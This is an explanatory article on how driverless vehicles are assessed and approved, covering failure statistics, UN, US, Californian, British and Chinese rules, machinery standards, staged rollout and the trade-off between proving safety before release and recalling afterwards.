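For the third step, 300 runs without a failure give 95 per cent confidence, by the rule of three, that the failure rate is at most 1 per cent per encounter. If the fleet meets ten deep stretches a year, that allows at most one entry every ten years on average. But if the developer staged all 300 runs in a clean, still pool, the result is weak evidence of how the fleet would perform at a brown creek in flood. The car in Waymo's flood recall detected the water but drove on, so the failure was in the stopping step.

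*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) separates requirements that a car passes or fails from "soft" ones, for which regulations give no strict measure. For a soft requirement, such as stopping in a sensible place, the manufacturer must show how the system responds in relevant scenarios and argue convincingly from those responses that it meets the requirement.

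After release, the developer monitors indicators that could show the claim to be false. For the flood claim, one indicator is the number of cars that enter water they had flagged, and the developer should suspend the claim after a single entry. An earlier sign is how often cars detect water with less than, say, ten metres to spare. If that becomes more common after an update, the operator can close roads before a car enters the water.

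There is some evidence that early signs work for ordinary crashes. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises a European Commission presentation from October 2026 that used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a study of human drivers. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, which means it would rank a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time. Following distance does not help with floods or closed lanes, so each claim needs its own indicator.

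The company that wants to release the car also writes the safety case, which is an obvious weakness. A long document can look thorough while leaving out a critical condition, and outsiders rarely get to read it.

### Who has to approve the car?

The table compares the main rules for driverless road vehicles in November 2026.

| Rules | Who judges the evidence | Approval before release? | Are rare conditions named? |
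|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 (not yet in force) | A national approval authority | Yes | Broad groups, such as critical situations and failures |
| US federal rules | The manufacturer, then NHTSA if problems appear | Only if the vehicle needs an exemption | No |
| California | The DMV, plus the utilities commission for passenger services | Yes | Emergency scenes |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | The government | Yes, once fully in force | No, only a general level of safety |
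| China | The industry ministry | Yes | Through standard test scenarios |

The UN rules are the closest thing to a world standard. A UN forum on vehicle regulations adopted them on 24 June 2026, with almost the same text under two treaties. As The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains, countries in the 1958 treaty accept one another's approvals. The 1998 treaty, which covers the United States, China and Canada, does not provide for this mutual recognition.

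Regulation No. 185, the version of the new driverless-vehicle rules under the 1958 treaty, can take effect in late January 2027 at the earliest. The United Nations' depositary notice (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation takes effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month. Under the 1998 treaty, each country still has to bring the rules into its own law or explain in writing why it can't, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The American vote in favour therefore did not by itself change the rules for American roads.

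Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system, credible tests, a safety case, a data recorder in each vehicle and monitoring after release. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely on these more than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This approach suits the long tail, because a company can tune its software to pass a fixed test, but it leaves much to each authority's judgement.

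The authorities are still working out how to use that judgement. GlobalAutoRegs lists a guidance document of 13 November on what evidence to provide. It also lists a British paper that found requirements with no instructions for assessing them, and a Japanese proposal to examine end-to-end models, whose mistakes are hard to reproduce and trace. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, cautioned that the rules are a beginning and do not definitively validate the technology.

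The EU already approves driverless systems under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). As adopted, the regulation suggests a target of no more than one death per 10 million hours of operation. Showing that a system meets this target with driving data alone would take about 30 million hours without a death, so manufacturers also need other evidence.

### American rules depend on the steering wheel

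*National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) explains that manufacturers in the United States certify their own cars as meeting federal standards, and that those standards don't explicitly address driverless systems. NHTSA asked for comments on a possible safety framework in *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) and announced work on a performance standard in March 2026.

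By law, such a standard must be practicable and objective, with objective test procedures. This is fairer to manufacturers because they can find out in advance whether they comply. But it is far easier to write an objective test of whether the car stops for the test pool than of whether the developer has looked hard enough for hazards, so the American standard may rely more on fixed tests, which the UN rules give less weight.

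A vehicle that breaks an existing standard, for example because it has no brake pedal, needs an exemption. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes a new approach in which the agency first authorises limited operation and can widen or change the terms later. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) reports that the robotaxi company Zoox has received permission under this approach to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. Waymo's cars have steering wheels and pedals, so they don't need an exemption for lacking them. Whether a vehicle gets the closest federal oversight before release can therefore depend on whether it has manual controls, even if nobody in the car uses them.

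NHTSA relies heavily on crash reports after a system is released. Between June and the end of 2025, it received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving driverless systems and 787 involving level 2 driver assistance. By July 2026, its contact with companies about such reports had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. However, the reports leave out cars that enter closed lanes or block fire engines without hitting anything.

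The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, told NHTSA that the figures lack context because they are not adjusted for miles driven. The alliance is right that a crash rate can't be calculated from 517 crashes without the mileage. Asking companies for the mileage would fix that, but the alliance instead proposed ending reports for level 2 systems. It argued that these systems will soon be in most new cars and that NHTSA has other sources, including complaints from owners. Yet four crash reports led NHTSA to open its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which is a level 2 system.

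NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on roadworks, emergency responders, remote assistance and safety cases. The comment period runs until July 2027. Fischer reports that Kevin Mullin's bill in Congress would go further on emergencies by requiring operators to answer a hotline within 30 seconds and to comply within two minutes with orders to keep cars out of an area. During the San Francisco power cut, city dispatchers waited far longer than 30 seconds on Waymo's hotline.

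### California, Britain and China

California issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and public deployment. State law also lets emergency officials order cars out of an area within two minutes. The rules that the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026 extended permits to heavy trucks. Earlier drafts proposed 50,000 test miles for a car at each testing stage. Driving 50,000 miles without a failure rules out only failures more frequent than about one in 17,000 miles, so the test can catch an unready system but can't establish that one is safe. The DMV's power to restrict a permit after issuing it has mattered more, as when Waymo lost access to the state's freeways.

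Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires government authorisation before a company can treat a car as self-driving. The act's safety principles must aim for cars to be at least as safe as those driven by careful and competent humans. The act also makes a company legally responsible for how the car drives and provides for inspectors to investigate incidents. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

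China published its mandatory standard, GB 44721, on 30 July 2026. It covers level 3 and level 4 systems and applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (Wang, 2026) describes separate minimum safety levels for different degrees of automation, user training to discourage over-reliance, and standardised test scenarios. Standard scenarios make companies easier to compare, but they also let every company know what to practise.

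### Barrels in a field

Job-site machines face fewer checks. ISO 17757 covers autonomous earth-moving and mining machines. It treats the machine and its site as one system, which includes controlling who enters the working area. ISO 18497, for farm machines, has separate parts on detecting obstacles, setting up operating zones and checking that the safeguards work. Both standards are voluntary, and neither involves a regulator's approval. The manufacturer and the site's owner judge most of the evidence.

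A draft of the farm standard shows how a fixed test can fail. It defined a barrel-shaped object that a machine had to detect. In 2016 the Danish researchers Steen, Christiansen and colleagues trained a neural network to find the barrel. The network detected it with 99.9 per cent precision in row crops but ignored people in the picture. The researchers concluded that the barrel couldn't ensure safety for machines that rely on cameras.

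The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an outside body to assess certain safety functions that use machine learning. The text refers to systems with "self-evolving behaviour", so it is arguable whether the requirement covers a model that stops learning before the machine leaves the factory. The regulation covers foreseeable risks in general and does not list rare conditions such as blowing dust. If an excavator does require outside assessment, that will still be a large change for a manufacturer used to certifying its own machines.

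### Releasing a system in stages

Because no test before release can prove that a system is safe, developers usually expand service in stages. They begin with a trained driver at the wheel, then remove the driver but carry no public passengers, and then open the service in a limited area. Each stage puts more people at risk, so evidence from the previous stage should justify it.

Suppose a system would fail seriously once every 500,000 miles, and the developer stops at the first such failure. In the first stage, engineers must also correctly recognise when a takeover has prevented one.

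| Stage | Miles | Chance of finishing without a serious failure |
|---|---|---|
| With a trained driver | 100,000 | 82% |
| Driverless, no public passengers | 1 million | 14% |
| Public service in a limited area | 10 million | Almost zero |

The system would have about an 11 per cent chance of reaching the public. Launching straight away would be much worse, because the developer would expect 20 serious failures in the first 10 million miles. But a system that failed once every 10 million miles would usually pass both early stages, so staging removes systems that fail often but usually doesn't reveal rare failures until later stages.

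A developer must make a new safety claim for each new city or type of weather, and the safety case helps to show which evidence still applies. Tests of the steering motor in Phoenix also apply in Denver, but results on stopping distance don't, because Denver has ice. Similarly, 10 million miles on dry roads would not prove that a vehicle is safe in snow. Evidence about school buses may transfer between two American cities but not to London, where there are no yellow buses with folding stop signs.

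Developers update their software every few weeks, so a single approval at launch would soon be out of date. Requiring full approval for every update, however, would delay urgent fixes. Under a Dutch proposal to the UN working group on AI, authorities would check how a company manages its data, models and changes, and the company would not need new approval for each new model. This would keep updates quick, but a company with a well-run process can still release a bad update.

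### Prove it first, or recall it later?

The best argument for requiring proof before release is that a recall begins with a failure on a public road. Pedestrians and firefighters never agreed to that risk, and every car in a fleet may share the same fault. Recalls can also be slow. NHTSA's inquiry into how Tesla's cars perform in poor visibility was still open after two years.

Waymo's recalls add to the case for checking before release. They concerned flooded roads, closed lanes, stopped school buses and a police officer's signal, all foreseeable situations that a competent examiner could have listed in advance.

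The opposing argument is that developers can't produce the proof people want before release. Test driving can't measure rare deaths before a service starts, and simulators leave out some of the strangest situations. An examiner would largely be reviewing the company's own evidence. Listing floods or roadworks wouldn't guarantee that the tests included the kind of flood or cone layout that a car later meets. Waymo had specifically addressed construction zones in June 2026, but its cars were driving into closed lanes again by October.

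Delaying release also leads to more deaths if the new system is safer. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND used a model to compare allowing driverless cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all scenarios, in some by hundreds of thousands over several decades. The researchers assumed that the cars were safer at launch and kept improving, but a regulator deciding on a first launch doesn't know whether either is true.

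The harm from a delay also depends on the size of the fleet. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo drives about 208 million miles a year. Human drivers at the 2024 national rate would cause about 2.5 deaths over that distance, so if Waymo's death rate were 80 per cent lower, a year's delay would lead to about two more deaths. By Waymo's own comparison, it would also lead to about 650 more injury crashes. If such cars drove a tenth of all American miles, the same delay would lead to about 3,200 more deaths.

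Wrongly approving or wrongly banning a system does far less harm when the fleet has only 100 cars. They would drive about 5 million miles a year, over which human drivers would cause 0.06 deaths on average. A system twice as deadly would add another 0.06, and banning a much safer one would leave slightly fewer deaths than that unprevented. This is a good reason to allow small trials on modest evidence and to demand much more before a fleet grows from hundreds of cars to tens of thousands, when the company will have a record that an examiner can check. NHTSA's new exemptions and California's permits can work this way, but a company whose cars have conventional controls can expand across much of the United States without federal permission.
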